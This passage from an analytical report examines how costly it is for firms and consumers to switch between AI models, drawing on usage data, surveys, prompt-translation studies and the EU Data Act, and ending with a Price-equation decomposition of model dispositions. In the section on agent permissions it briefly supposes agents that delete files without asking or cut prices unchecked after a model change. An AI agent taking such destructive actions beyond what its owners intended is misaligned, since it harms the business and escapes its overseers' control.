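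Software can do part of the work of adapting prompts to a new model. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, built a system for Amazon's product catalogue that reads a description of the new model, restructures the prompt to suit it, and tests the result. They tried it on 128,000 labelled examples of tasks such as finding a laptop's screen size on its product page. On Nova Lite, an untranslated prompt scored 75.1% on a measure that combines how many attributes the model found with how many it got right. Automatic translation scored 76.5% and human experts 76.6%, and the automatic version needed 97% less manual rewriting. The meaning of the task, such as what counts as a colour, carried over reliably between models, but the rules about output layout and each provider's formatting conventions had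 to change.

Wang and colleagues' system instead compares prompts tuned for the old and new models on a few sample tasks, records how they differ, and applies those differences to the firm's other prompts. On two harder tests of software work, it improved results by 27% and 39% over reusing the old prompts unchanged. Coding agents can also rewrite the code a firm uses to send requests to a model, and test new prompt wording by themselves. How well this works depends on whether the firm can tell a good answer from a bad one, because the agent has no other target.

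### Prompts that fit a model's dispositions

Staff write some parts of a prompt in response to how the current model tends to behave. Tursio's old prompts, for example, relied on GPT-4's tendency to guess at unstated rules. When a customer asked how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 often failed to sort the results by date unless the prompt told it to. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely than earlier models and guesses less at unstated rules. GPT-4.1 could do the task, since it passed every test once the instructions were explicit.

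In a second case from Verint's figures, Claude 3 Haiku said it didn't know 11.7% of the time and the larger Qwen3 model 1.1%, given the same prompt and the same questions from Verint's own test set. On the public questions they were close, at 5.5% and 4.5%, so how often a model says it doesn't know depends on the material as well as the model.

Suppose a firm uses a cautious model and has instructed it to answer directly and leave out warnings unless someone is in immediate danger. The instruction brings the model to about the level of caution the firm wants. The same instruction might make a bold model give no warnings at all, because the firm wrote it to offset the old model's caution. Adjusting a prompt to one model's dispositions therefore makes it harder to switch to a model with different ones.

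Interface standards can make two models accept the same request, but not respond to it in the same way. As standards spread, the cost of reconnecting to a new model should fall, but the cost of adjusting to different behaviour remains. If that cost grows with the difference in behaviour, a buyer who moves to a cheaper model that acts much like her current one would have little to redo, while a buyer who moves because she wants different values would have more. Standards would then help buyers switch for a lower price more than they help buyers switch for different values.

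The effect may not be large. A firm that dislikes its model's caution would gladly delete the instructions it wrote to offset that caution, and deleting them takes little work. Wang and colleagues also found losses between models of the same family, which often resemble each other in manner, as Parikh's tests suggest, so the losses must have other causes too, such as differences in format and training data. None of the experiments above grouped its results by how much the models differed in disposition, so the size of the effect is unknown.

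Simpler, more precise prompts may make a model easier to replace. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that the more precise a prompt is, the more likely different models are to behave alike. He suggests splitting one complicated agent into several that each do one thing.

### Test suites

A test suite is a collection of sample requests with a way of judging the answers. Without one, a firm learns how a new model behaves only once customers are using it. Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer of the sales-software company 6sense, told IT Brew that her company's tests turn changing models "from a leap of faith into a regression test", which is a routine check that nothing has broken. Tests take much more work to write than to reuse, so most of the work falls on the first move. Casey and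 colleagues, for example, graded a sample of answers by hand to check how far they could trust their automatic grader, but they need to do that only once for each set of questions.

Grading a new model's answers is harder than generating them. The best automatic grader that Casey and colleagues found accepted about 90% of the correct answers to Verint's own questions, but also about 38% of the wrong ones. They corrected for this statistically. A firm that trusted such a grader without a correction could easily choose the wrong replacement. The grader was also a language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, so the test suite would need updating when that model went out of service.

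Tests can also favour the model they were developed with. Tursio's engineers had worked on their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed every test, so any other model could only match it or do worse. To prepare for future changes, they later drew up 110 questions from real customers' use, some of them deliberately vague. A firm that wants a model because of the model's values would also need to test things such as when it refuses and whether it admits doubt. Verint's tests covered some of this because the company prefers no answer to a confident wrong one.

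### Fine-tuned models and embeddings

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a firm's own examples. If the model's developer keeps its weights private, the fine-tuned version stays on the machines of the developer or of a cloud company that sells the model, and the firm can't take it away. The firm can still use its examples to train another model, though IT Brew notes that the results are hard to reproduce. Firms that fine-tune open-weight models keep the result and can run it anywhere.

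An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, which lets software find documents similar to a question. Each embedding model produces different numbers for the same text, so a firm that changes embedding models has to convert its whole document collection again. But the model that finds the documents and the model that writes the answer can come from different developers. Help Net Security's *Your enterprise AI footprint is about three times bigger than your model* (2026) reports that companies commonly use open models for embeddings and document search, based on the security company Snyk's analysis of 3,044 corporate environments. Such a company can replace the model that writes its answers without rebuilding its document index.

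Bloomston says that fine-tuned models, embeddings, prompts fitted to one model's quirks and past test results are the hardest things to move, and that 6sense keeps them to a minimum. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey report from the investment firm a16z, says that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning and now prefer to write better prompts and send different tasks to different models.

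### Agents and their permissions

An AI agent takes actions as well as answering questions, so its owner has to decide what it may access. In Snyk's analysis, 46.9% of the organisations using AI had adopted agents, connections built on the Model Context Protocol, or both. Companies' AI systems were about three times as extensive when the surrounding software and data were counted along with the models. Most of that software and data stays the same when a company replaces the model, but the agent's permissions might have to change.

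People can rely on a model's habits in place of written rules without noticing. If an agent always asks before it deletes a file, its owner may never have written a rule against deleting files. A replacement that deletes without asking would cause much more damage with the same permissions. Gualtieri gives the example of a pricing agent that might cut a price after a change of model and sell 10,000 units before anyone noticed. Strict limits enforced by ordinary software reduce this risk because they apply whichever model is running. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that companies are often unsure even what they would need to move.

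Companies that make the software agents work with can also make a model hard to replace. CIO Dive reports that Forrester has warned that new rules at SAP, which sells software for running large businesses, would restrict other companies' agents from working with its systems except through routes SAP approves. An affected customer could prefer a rival's model but have no practical way to use that model with the customer's own business data.

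### Cached and stored state

When many of an agent's requests begin with the same long text, a provider can store the processed version and charge less for reusing it. A customer who switches providers loses that discount until the new provider has processed the text once. The loss is minor for a single switch but larger for a customer who changes models often.

Stored reasoning makes a model even harder to replace. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers return these steps in encrypted form or keep them on their own servers. Mozilla.ai's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* cites OpenAI's results with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the model could keep its reasoning from one turn to the next and shorten long histories automatically, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote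 a sixth as much output. The encrypted reasoning works only with OpenAI. A developer can give another model a plain-text summary of the work, but the summary keeps the conclusions and loses the reasoning behind them.

Mozilla.ai sells a rival way of managing this, and the article proposes that developers keep their own readable record and treat the provider's version as temporary. Customers lose the most when they switch models in the middle of a long task. Those who finish each task first have no half-finished reasoning to lose, but they still lose any long-term memory that the provider holds. Good notes can also help, as they did for the writer at Asimov's Addendum.

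It is less clear whether an agent keeps its character after a move. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved agents, along with their stored state, between the models GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek and measured how often they complied after coming under pressure. The stored state had a strong effect on Gemma, where the agents behaved more like they had on their old model, but little effect on GLM, where they behaved like GLM. The three models were similar to begin with, complying 94% to 97% of the time, so the test could not show what happens when models differ sharply.

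### A person's chat history and memory

Consumers have no prompts or test suites to move, but a long-time user may have an assistant that knows her job, her children's names and how she likes her emails written. Much of that is text, which is easy to move. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations. Anthropic and Google have released import tools, in which the user asks her old assistant to write out what it remembers about her and gives the answer to the new one. This takes a few minutes, and she can read what she is moving.

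When a user switches AI assistants and imports her saved notes, the new assistant gets only what the old one recorded. The notes leave out what she had grown used to, such as how blunt the old assistant was. Some of her saved preferences may also be corrections to the old assistant. If she once told it to stop flattering her, and the new one doesn't flatter, the imported note could make the new one needlessly harsh. She can delete the note quickly, but only if she works out that it is the cause.

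Personalisation that isn't stored as text is harder to move. *Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues) studies systems that represent each user's preferences as a string of numbers, which the model reads alongside the user's words. The numbers become useless when the underlying model changes, and the usual fix is to retrain them all. The paper proposes a small program that converts the old numbers for the new model.

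### Contracts, approval and staff skills

A contract can keep a firm from switching even when no technical obstacle remains. Carlsson told IT Brew that few AI contracts set out how a customer can take its data, models and agents with it when it leaves, and he advises against long commitments. He also notes that providers often subsidise early use, so staff across a company adopt tools that the technology department later has to support. The introductory discounts in Farrell and Klemperer's theory work in much the same way.

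A new supplier also has to pass a firm's checks. Verint's reviewers ruled out many models before Casey and colleagues tested any. Among the finalists, Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the most correct answers, but it was relatively expensive and was unavailable in three of the four overseas regions they compared. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies said they prefer to buy AI products from suppliers they already have, because of trust, ease of purchase and fit with their existing systems. A firm that approves several models in advance will find it easier to choose one for its values.

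Staff have to learn how a new model behaves, and each provider publishes its own advice on writing prompts. This effort is mostly learning, so people who already use several models have done much of it.

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has regulated the contracts and data transfers involved in switching between data processing services, the Act's term for cloud computing. A provider may require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move isn't technically feasible. It must also let customers take their data with them, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

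The switching rules don't name AI models, but they seem to cover a model that customers reach over the internet and pay for by the token, because they apply to on-demand network access to shared computing resources that can grow or shrink with use. If so, customers could take their own inputs and outputs with them, but not the provider's trade secrets, which a provider might argue include a fine-tuned model's weights or its encrypted reasoning. Providers of basic computing, such as servers, have to help customers get equivalent results from a new provider. Providers of ready-made software have a lighter duty to offer open interfaces and export data in a usable format, so the Act doesn't give customers a right to a new model that behaves like the old one.

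Regulators are also looking at the cloud companies through which many firms buy models. According to CIO Dive, the European Commission said in 2026 that Amazon and Microsoft should face the EU's stricter rules for dominant digital platforms, partly because their cloud customers appear to face lock-in and high switching costs.

### What firms say about the total cost

Few firms publish accounts as detailed as Verint's, so most figures for the total cost come from surveys. Flanigan (2026), in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, reports a survey for Zapier, which connects business applications. IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* details the IBM survey that Wright described. Stacklok followed its 2025 survey with a larger one that reportedly came out in October 2026. All the sponsors sell related products or invest in the field.

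| Sponsor and its interest | Who answered | What they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zapier, which sells software for connecting and swapping AI models | 542 US executives and decision-makers at organisations that pay for AI, January–February 2026 | 89% could switch vendors within four weeks; of those who had tried to move, 58% said the move failed or took far more effort than expected |
| IBM, which sells AI software and services | 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries, February–April 2026 | 71% would find switching difficult; 75% of those who had switched or tried in the past two years had found it difficult |
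| Stacklok, which sells software for managing agents' connections | 520 technical leaders | Reportedly, 8% rely on one provider and 57% expect a full migration to take four months or more |
| a16z, which invests in OpenAI | 100 senior executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest, published January 2026 | 81% use three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier |

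In Zapier's survey, 89% of respondents thought they could switch within four weeks, and 58% of those who had tried to move said the move failed or was harder than expected. Flanigan treats the first figure as wishful thinking, but both can be true. Two-thirds of respondents had tried to move, so about 38% of all respondents had a bad experience. Only 11% did not think they could switch within four weeks, so at least 27% had a bad experience and still believed they could. A move that took three weeks when the firm expected three days would fit both answers. The 58% also combines failed moves with difficult ones, which have very different consequences for selection because a firm that moved with difficulty still moved.

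Zapier's respondents were also judging a vendor switch, which could mean replacing one chat subscription, while Stacklok's were judging a full migration, which means moving everything a company has built. Both groups were guessing about the future, perhaps without knowing much about their own systems. In IBM's survey, 91% said they did not fully understand how their organisation depends on its AI suppliers and models. Snyk found that nearly half of the companies it analysed declared no AI models in their code and used AI only through other companies' products. Such a company can change the product, but it may not be able to choose the model inside it.

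About 72% of the executives IBM surveyed said they would accept 20% higher costs for more flexibility with AI vendors. That would be a large sum for many firms, but a survey answer doesn't commit them to paying it.

The a16z report says that switching costs are rising, citing the many OpenAI customers who still use older models because they adopted them early and the models work well enough. That shows inertia but not necessarily lock-in. The respondents came from a commercial database and were not a random sample, and the report warns that they may be further ahead with AI than most large companies.

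## What usage records show about switching and using several models

Usage records show which models customers sent requests to and when, whereas surveys depend on what executives expect or remember. Most of the public evidence from these records comes from OpenRouter, and most of the rest from Microsoft Azure, a cloud platform through which many firms buy OpenAI's models.

### Two sets of records

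Demirer and colleagues copied their OpenRouter data from the company's public web pages, which list each model's daily token count. The daily series is complete from January 2025 and covers nearly every model sold through an API. But the data combine all customers, so they can't show whether a particular customer switched models.

Their Azure data record each firm's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025, so researchers can follow one firm over time. But Azure sold a narrower range of models. Only OpenAI's were in wide use there, and Azure began selling Claude after the period ended. A firm that moved half its work from OpenAI's models to Claude would therefore appear in these records to have halved its use of AI.

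OpenRouter's customers probably find switching easier than most buyers do, because they have chosen a service whose main attraction is access to many models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, expect them to be unusually willing to experiment, and put OpenRouter's share of the whole market for model use at just under 1%. Buyers who settle on one model may also leave OpenRouter, since buying directly from the developer saves its 5.5% fee. Their accounts then go quiet, and they look the same in the records as buyers who gave up the model.

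### Turnover

None of the ten models that OpenRouter's customers used most in December 2025 existed in February. Together they handled about 60% of the platform's tokens in December, double their share in September. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the leading models early in 2025, had a negligible share by the end of the year.

The lead also passed between developers. This matters more for value-based selection, because a developer's models tend to keep the same manner from one version to the next, as Parikh found. Anthropic had up to half of all use in early 2025 and Google just over 40% by the middle of the year, while DeepSeek peaked at 20%. From late August, xAI took a large share with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model for programming. The market stayed about as concentrated throughout, with the leading developer holding between 25% and 50%.

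*State of AI* interprets the quick rise of new models as a sign that switching is easy. One of its examples is MiniMax, a Chinese developer that went from no use to substantial use in one quarter. But a new model can also rise quickly because new customers arrive or existing customers bring new work.

### What a new model takes from older ones

Demirer and colleagues examined several major releases to see where a new model's use comes from. For each release on OpenRouter, they plotted daily use of the new model and of the five most popular existing models for 20 days before and after the launch. They ran a similar comparison on Azure, using the share of firms that used each model.

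| New model | Where and when | What happened to the older models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenRouter, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained; GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenRouter, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept substantial use |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenRouter, February 2025 | No clear loss for any rival; total use grew |
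| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenRouter, spring 2025 | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped growing, with no sudden break |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | OpenRouter, August 2025 | No visible change for rivals, though the new model gained a huge share within a week |
| GPT-4o | Azure, May 2024 | The two most popular models lost users at once and steeply |

Buyers of Sonnet, one of Anthropic's lines of Claude models, mostly replaced one version with the next. Demirer and colleagues take this as evidence that Anthropic's models differ from other developers' in ways that public benchmarks miss. Andrey Fradkin, one of the four, had already studied the first of these releases in *Demand for LLMs* (2025). He points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini was cheaper ($1.25 per million input tokens against $3) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (72.9% against 60.4%).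 He suggests that programmers may prefer Claude's "vibes", which would be a preference about disposition, but he also mentions branding and closer integration with particular coding tools.

The records are consistent with all of these explanations, and also with switching costs. Someone whose prompts and habits suit one Sonnet model will probably have less to redo when switching to the next Sonnet than to a Gemini model, even if she doesn't care about the character of either. An application that changes its default model can also move all its users at once, whatever they think of the new one.

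The 20-day window is also short. In the worked model above, a high switching cost makes buyers leave slowly, over many periods, so 20 days would catch very few of them. Total use was growing throughout, so a rival could lose customers to a new model and still show rising use because it gained others. After Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 stopped growing but didn't shrink, and some of the growth they would have had may have gone to Gemini. So the absence of a sudden drop is weak evidence that customers wouldn't move between developers.

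In the Azure case, firms quickly left older models for GPT-4o, and the popular models they left were OpenAI's own. Moving to a vendor's newer model was evidently easy for them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* likewise reports that far more teams upgraded within a vendor than changed vendor.

### Users who stay

*State of AI*, written by people from OpenRouter and a16z, had better data for following users. It used OpenRouter's internal records of billions of requests, which did not include the text of the requests. For each model, it grouped users into cohorts by the month they started using the model, then measured retention, the share of a cohort that uses the model again in a later month. A user who skips two months and returns in the third counts as retained in the third, so the share can rise as well as fall.

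Most users left quickly, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and about 40% of those who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were active in month five. Later cohorts of both models had much lower retention. The difference between cohorts was sharpest for GPT-4o mini, whose July 2024 cohort stayed while later cohorts all left much faster, at similar rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never had a loyal cohort.

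The study calls this the glass slipper effect, after Cinderella. When a new model is the first to solve a problem that some users have, they build their software and habits around that model. According to the study, "strong lock-in effects" keep them using it after rivals catch up.

The retention measure doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it counts users and not how much they use the model. A programmer who had moved nearly all her work to a rival, but opened Claude 4 Sonnet once in month five to compare, would still count as retained, so users can look more loyal than they are. The measure also treats an upgrade as a departure. Users who moved entirely to Claude 4.5 Sonnet after its release at the end of September 2025 stopped counting towards Claude 4 Sonnet's retention, although they were still using an Anthropic model. This makes users look less loyal to the developer than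 they are.

The data stop in November 2025, which complicates the comparison between cohorts. If the month of arrival counts as month zero, the June cohort of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached month five in the last month of the study, and no later cohort of that model reached it. The later cohorts must therefore have fallen behind before month five. They may well have stayed behind, but the data end too early to show this.

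Even if the gap between cohorts is real, it doesn't show that the loyal users are locked in. They may have compared the rivals and prefer their model, rather than staying because switching would cost too much. The first people to try a new model probably include many who had been waiting for what it offers, while later arrivals include more who are just curious. That difference alone would give the first cohort the best retention, even with no switching costs.

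*State of AI* found that some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back. For example, retention in the April 2025 cohort of DeepSeek R1 rose around month three. This favours fit over switching costs as the reason users stay with a model, because people who left and returned were not locked in. The records don't show whether they tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work, as *State of AI* supposes, or came back because a free offer elsewhere ended.

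Temporary discounts would help to tell the explanations apart, as they did for packaged groceries. But closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, rarely change price. Demirer and colleagues found price changes in only 1.8% of weekly observations for closed models, against 5.5% for open ones. Grok Code Fast 1 comes closest to such a test, because xAI made it free in some coding applications at launch. By late 2025 it was the most used model on OpenRouter among those that write out intermediate reasoning, even without counting the free launch traffic. The free period may have created habits, or it may only have let people find out that they liked the model, which is closer to Ben's problem of not having looked.

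OpenRouter's investors may gain from how people read these figures. According to Nagle and Yue, a16z helped fund OpenRouter in a $40 million round. The study's lead author was an a16z employee, and the study doesn't mention the investment. It concludes that customers will keep using many developers' models, which favors OpenRouter because it sells access to all of them. The finding of lock-in doesn't benefit OpenRouter in the same way. Outsiders can't recalculate either finding because the records are private.

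### How fast turnover and loyal users fit together

The leading models change within months even though some users stay with one model for half a year, mostly because total use is growing quickly. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later. That is growth of about 25% a month, or a tripling every five months.

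Suppose a model has 20% of the market, keeps every customer for five months, and wins no new ones. If each customer's use stays the same while the market triples, its share falls to 6.7%. If it keeps only 40% of its customers, as happened in the two loyal cohorts, its share falls to 2.7%. Either way, newer models have probably overtaken it.

The new use can come from existing customers. A firm might keep its customer-service assistant on GPT-4o mini, which works well enough, and build a coding agent on Claude. GPT-4o mini would then lose share without losing the customer. Switching costs discourage firms from moving work that already runs on a model, but they have little effect on which model firms choose for new work.

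So shares can change quickly while most existing work stays where it is. A buyer who prefers a model's dispositions can easily choose it when she starts something new, and she may then keep it for as long as that work lasts. In a market that grows this fast, shares mostly reflect where recent work went and are weak evidence of whether buyers would move work that is already running.

Model turnover on OpenRouter also exaggerates how much buyers switch developers. When Claude 4 Sonnet displaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ranking of models changed but Anthropic kept most of the use. Upgrades within one developer's range can't explain the changes of lead between Anthropic, Google and xAI.

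### Using several models

Multi-homing means using several models in the same period. A firm that already uses a rival's model has done some of the work of switching to it, such as opening an account, gaining some experience, and perhaps getting approval from its own reviewers.

In the Azure data, slightly more than half of the firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, down from more than three-quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used at least two models in June 2025 still put over 90% of their use on one of them. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these firms were trying out other models, not dividing their work between models. A substantial minority used a second model for at least 15% of their tokens.

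Together, these figures mean that more than three-quarters of the firms relied on one model for over 90% of their use. Just over half of all the firms used only one model.

It is uncertain how far this applies beyond Azure, and the data can overstate or understate how many firms use several suppliers. Because the data count models rather than developers, a firm that used GPT-4o for hard questions and GPT-4o mini for easy ones counted as multi-homing, although it had a single supplier. So did a firm that was halfway through an upgrade that month. But a firm that bought GPT-4o from Azure and Claude directly from Anthropic counted as using one model. Each firm also counts once, whatever its size, so if the largest users spread their work more widely, committed single-model users would account for a smaller share of tokens than of firms.

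The data also stop in June 2025. A shorter version, published by three of the four authors in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, uses only OpenRouter data. The abstract of Demirer and colleagues' newer version doesn't cover multi-homing, so the Azure result still rests on the 2025 working paper. That result contrasts with the a16z survey, in which most large companies reported using three or more model families. Both could be right, since a company can use three families and still send nearly everything to one.

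Applications' usage looks quite different from firms'. Fradkin studied four applications that used OpenRouter in early 2025: two coding assistants, Cline and Roo Code, and two applications for chatting with invented characters, SillyTavern and Shapes Inc. All four used a mix of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both coding assistants, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek's models also had substantial use.

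But an application's records combine the choices of many people. If half of Cline's programmers used only Claude and half used only Gemini, Cline would show an even mix even though nobody was multi-homing. Fradkin's result shows that programmers using the same tool disagree about which model is best, but not that any one of them uses several. The disagreement is still useful for value-based selection, because it means the tool doesn't impose one model's dispositions on everyone.

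A firm that sends 5% of its requests to a rival model has still begun learning to use it, and can compare how the two models behave on its own work. Whether the firm then switches depends on the remaining work, such as moving prompts and permissions. The Azure data can't show how many of these trials led to a switch, because a firm's next supplier may not have been on Azure.

### The premium for closed models

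Buyers also stay with closed models when cheaper open ones seem just as good. Nagle and Yue measured this on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, using daily token counts, prices, and scores from two organisations that test models. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and accounted for over 95% of spending. Weighted by use, open models cost about 16% as much as closed ones, and they scored about 90% as well on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The average time for an open model to match the best closed model's score fell from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 13 weeks in early 2025.

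Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where a customer used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and better on the tests. If every such customer had switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70%. They estimate the saving across the whole market at $24.8 billion for 2025, with a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion depending on the method. The figure is rough because they extrapolated it from a platform with under 1% of the market.

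They don't claim that switching costs explain the gap, and they list brand loyalty, trust, poor information and wariness of foreign models as other possible reasons. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* treats the premium as evidence that switching costs matter. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a name in their software, so if they still pay six times as much, the technical connection isn't what stops them. Having to redo prompts, tests and approvals could still deter them, but they would mostly do that work once and save money every month.

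If moving costs $600, as in the earlier example, a firm that spends $1,000 a month on a closed model would save about $830 a month by switching to one at a sixth of the price, and would recover the cost within a month. A firm that spends $5 a month would need about 12 years. Switching costs can therefore explain why small customers stay with closed models. They are a weaker explanation for large customers, unless moving costs them far more than $600, which is possible because large firms often have more to move. But when a heavy user keeps paying the premium for a long time, the reasons are more likely to be lasting ones, such as better results on its own work, trust in the supplier, or a preference for how the model behaves.

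The tests also miss much of what buyers want. Neither price nor GPQA measures how often a model refuses, how it talks, or whether it works reliably inside a coding tool. *State of AI* suggests that some users choose open models for role-play because open models have fewer content filters. That would be a preference about disposition, and it would favor open models, unlike the closed premium. The study had no access to the text of users' requests, so this is a guess about motives.

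Customers don't always pick the cheapest option even when the model is the same. Demirer and colleagues found large price differences between companies hosting the same open model, and estimated that a price 1% lower goes with about 1.1% more use. That is a weak response for nearly the same product, and some of it may come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host when the customer doesn't. Hosts do differ in speed, reliability and rules about customer data, and some serve a slightly altered version of the model. But a customer who changes hosts has no prompts to rewrite and gets almost the same dispositions. If customers pass up savings when switching is this easy, some of the premium for closed models probably has nothing to do with the models' values or the cost of adapting to a new one.

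### How large was the open share?

Demirer and colleagues give different figures for open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens. They write in their introduction that the share was "consistently below 30%", but their chart of market shares shows it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December. They don't explain the difference in either place.

Free use may explain the difference between the two figures. Some hosts offer models for free, and excluding free use of popular open models would lower a count. Demirer and colleagues removed free requests from some of their analyses but not others, and they don't say whether only one of the two figures excludes them.

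Other counts of the same platform don't settle the matter. Nagle and Yue found between 15% and 30% from May to September 2025, a period that includes the August peak. *State of AI* implies an average of about 27% over the year to November 2025, with the share reaching about a third by the end. Tunguz (2025), an investor who follows OpenRouter's figures, gives 22% to 25% for most of the year, with a brief peak of 35%. All three counts are lower than 45%, but two of them go above 30%, so "consistently below 30%" is doubtful too. The open share in 2025 was probably about a quarter for most of the year and well over 30% at its peak. Using either the 45% or the 30% as evidence of how freely buyers moved means relying on an unexplained choice of method.

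### The change in 2026

The gap between open and closed models then narrowed sharply. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives weekly totals for OpenRouter and for the closed models of the American developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four | Everything else | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
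| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The share barely changed in a year and then fell by almost two-thirds in six months. The 23% isn't directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80%, which covers every developer's closed models over five months. "Everything else" in the table includes other developers' closed models and all open models, including those from Google and OpenAI. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* also reports a low share for closed models. In an undated snapshot of OpenRouter, they have 30.9% of the tokens that he could classify, and open models have 69.1%. If the snapshot comes from about the same time as the 23% figure, other developers' closed models would account for roughly the difference of 8 percentage points.

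Combined use of the four developers' closed models nearly tripled between January and July 2026, while use of all other models rose more than fifteenfold and accounted for 83% of the added tokens. This fits the growth pattern above, in which old work mostly stays and new work goes elsewhere. Some customers did move existing work. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. That is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which the heaviest users gain most from switching and recover the cost soonest.

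Token shares also overstate how much spending has shifted. If closed models still cost six times as much, the four developers would take about 64% of the spending with 23% of the tokens. Their actual share is probably lower, because some newer open models are expensive. Moonshot AI priced Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens when it came out in July 2026, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both measures matter for which models spread, because token shares indicate which models' dispositions people encounter, while spending indicates which developers can afford to train successors.

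The fall to 23% is weak evidence about buyers' values, because price is the more obvious cause and the models that gained differ in character. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything and DeepSeek V3.2 almost nothing, though both come from Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. If buyers moved to cheap models without regard to such differences, the dispositions that spread would be those of whichever cheap models offered the best value for money.

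## Retired models, new versions and withdrawn access

The Sonnet users who moved from one version to the next stayed with Anthropic but used a different model each time. A buyer can be tied to a developer for years while the model she uses and its dispositions change, so she can stay loyal to the developer without staying with the values she first chose.

### Loyalty to a developer

Ana compared the rival models last month and liked her own best. Suppose its developer replaces it with a version that flatters her more and warns her less, and she would now prefer a rival. If she doesn't compare them again, she stays because she hasn't looked, like Ben. If she does, and finds that the switching costs outweigh the benefit to her, she is locked in, like Chloe. Her monthly payment stays the same throughout, so anyone looking only at payment records could mistake her for a satisfied customer.

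Sellers often make the newer model the default. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities that subscribe to ChatGPT get its newest models automatically, and can turn older ones back on only for a limited period. A firm that uses the API chooses a specific model and keeps it until the developer shuts it down. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown date and a substitute for each model.

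Companies that resell models do much the same. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers models from several developers. When GitHub (2026) retired some of them, it suggested Claude Opus 4.6 to users of Claude Opus 4.1, and GPT-5.2 to users of GPT-5. The advice is sensible for users who want to avoid disruption, but a user who follows it hasn't compared the new model's manner with a rival's.

A buyer who stays with one developer may still get a model with a different character. Parikh found that manner mostly persists from one version to the next, but Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than its predecessors at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Putting such changes on the same scale as changes in market share helps in judging how much they matter.

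### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price, who worked on the theory of natural selection, published an equation that splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. One part arises because some kinds leave more offspring than others, and the other because offspring differ from their parents. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, calls the first part selection and the second transmission. Andersen, in *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis*, applies the equation to firms and calls the second part the innovation effect, which includes imitation, learning and random drift as well as invention.

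For AI models, write $x_i$ for developer $i$'s share of use and $z_i$ for its models' score on some disposition, and mark the later values with a dash. The change in the average score is

$$\Delta \bar z = \sum_i (x_i' - x_i)\,z_i \;+\; \sum_i x_i'\,(z_i' - z_i).$$

The first sum is the change that would have occurred if developers' shares had shifted but every model had stayed the same. The second is the change within each developer's models, weighted by the developer's new share.

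Suppose developers A and B each hold half the market, and their models score 0.8 and 0.4 for caution on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.6. Buyers favour caution, and A's share rises to 54%. This adds

$$0.04 \times 0.8 - 0.04 \times 0.4 = 0.016$$

to the average. A then releases a new version that scores 0.7, while B's model stays as it was. This takes away

$$0.54 \times 0.1 = 0.054.$$

The average falls from 0.6 to 0.562, although buyers favoured caution. To keep it at 0.6, buyers would have had to give A two-thirds of the market.

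Some economists divide the second sum further. *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth* (Holm, 2014) describes a common method that adds a term for the overlap between the two kinds of change. In the example, A's new version would have taken away 0.050 if A had kept its old share. The other 0.004 comes from the buyers who had just joined A for its caution of 0.8 and then got a version with 0.7.

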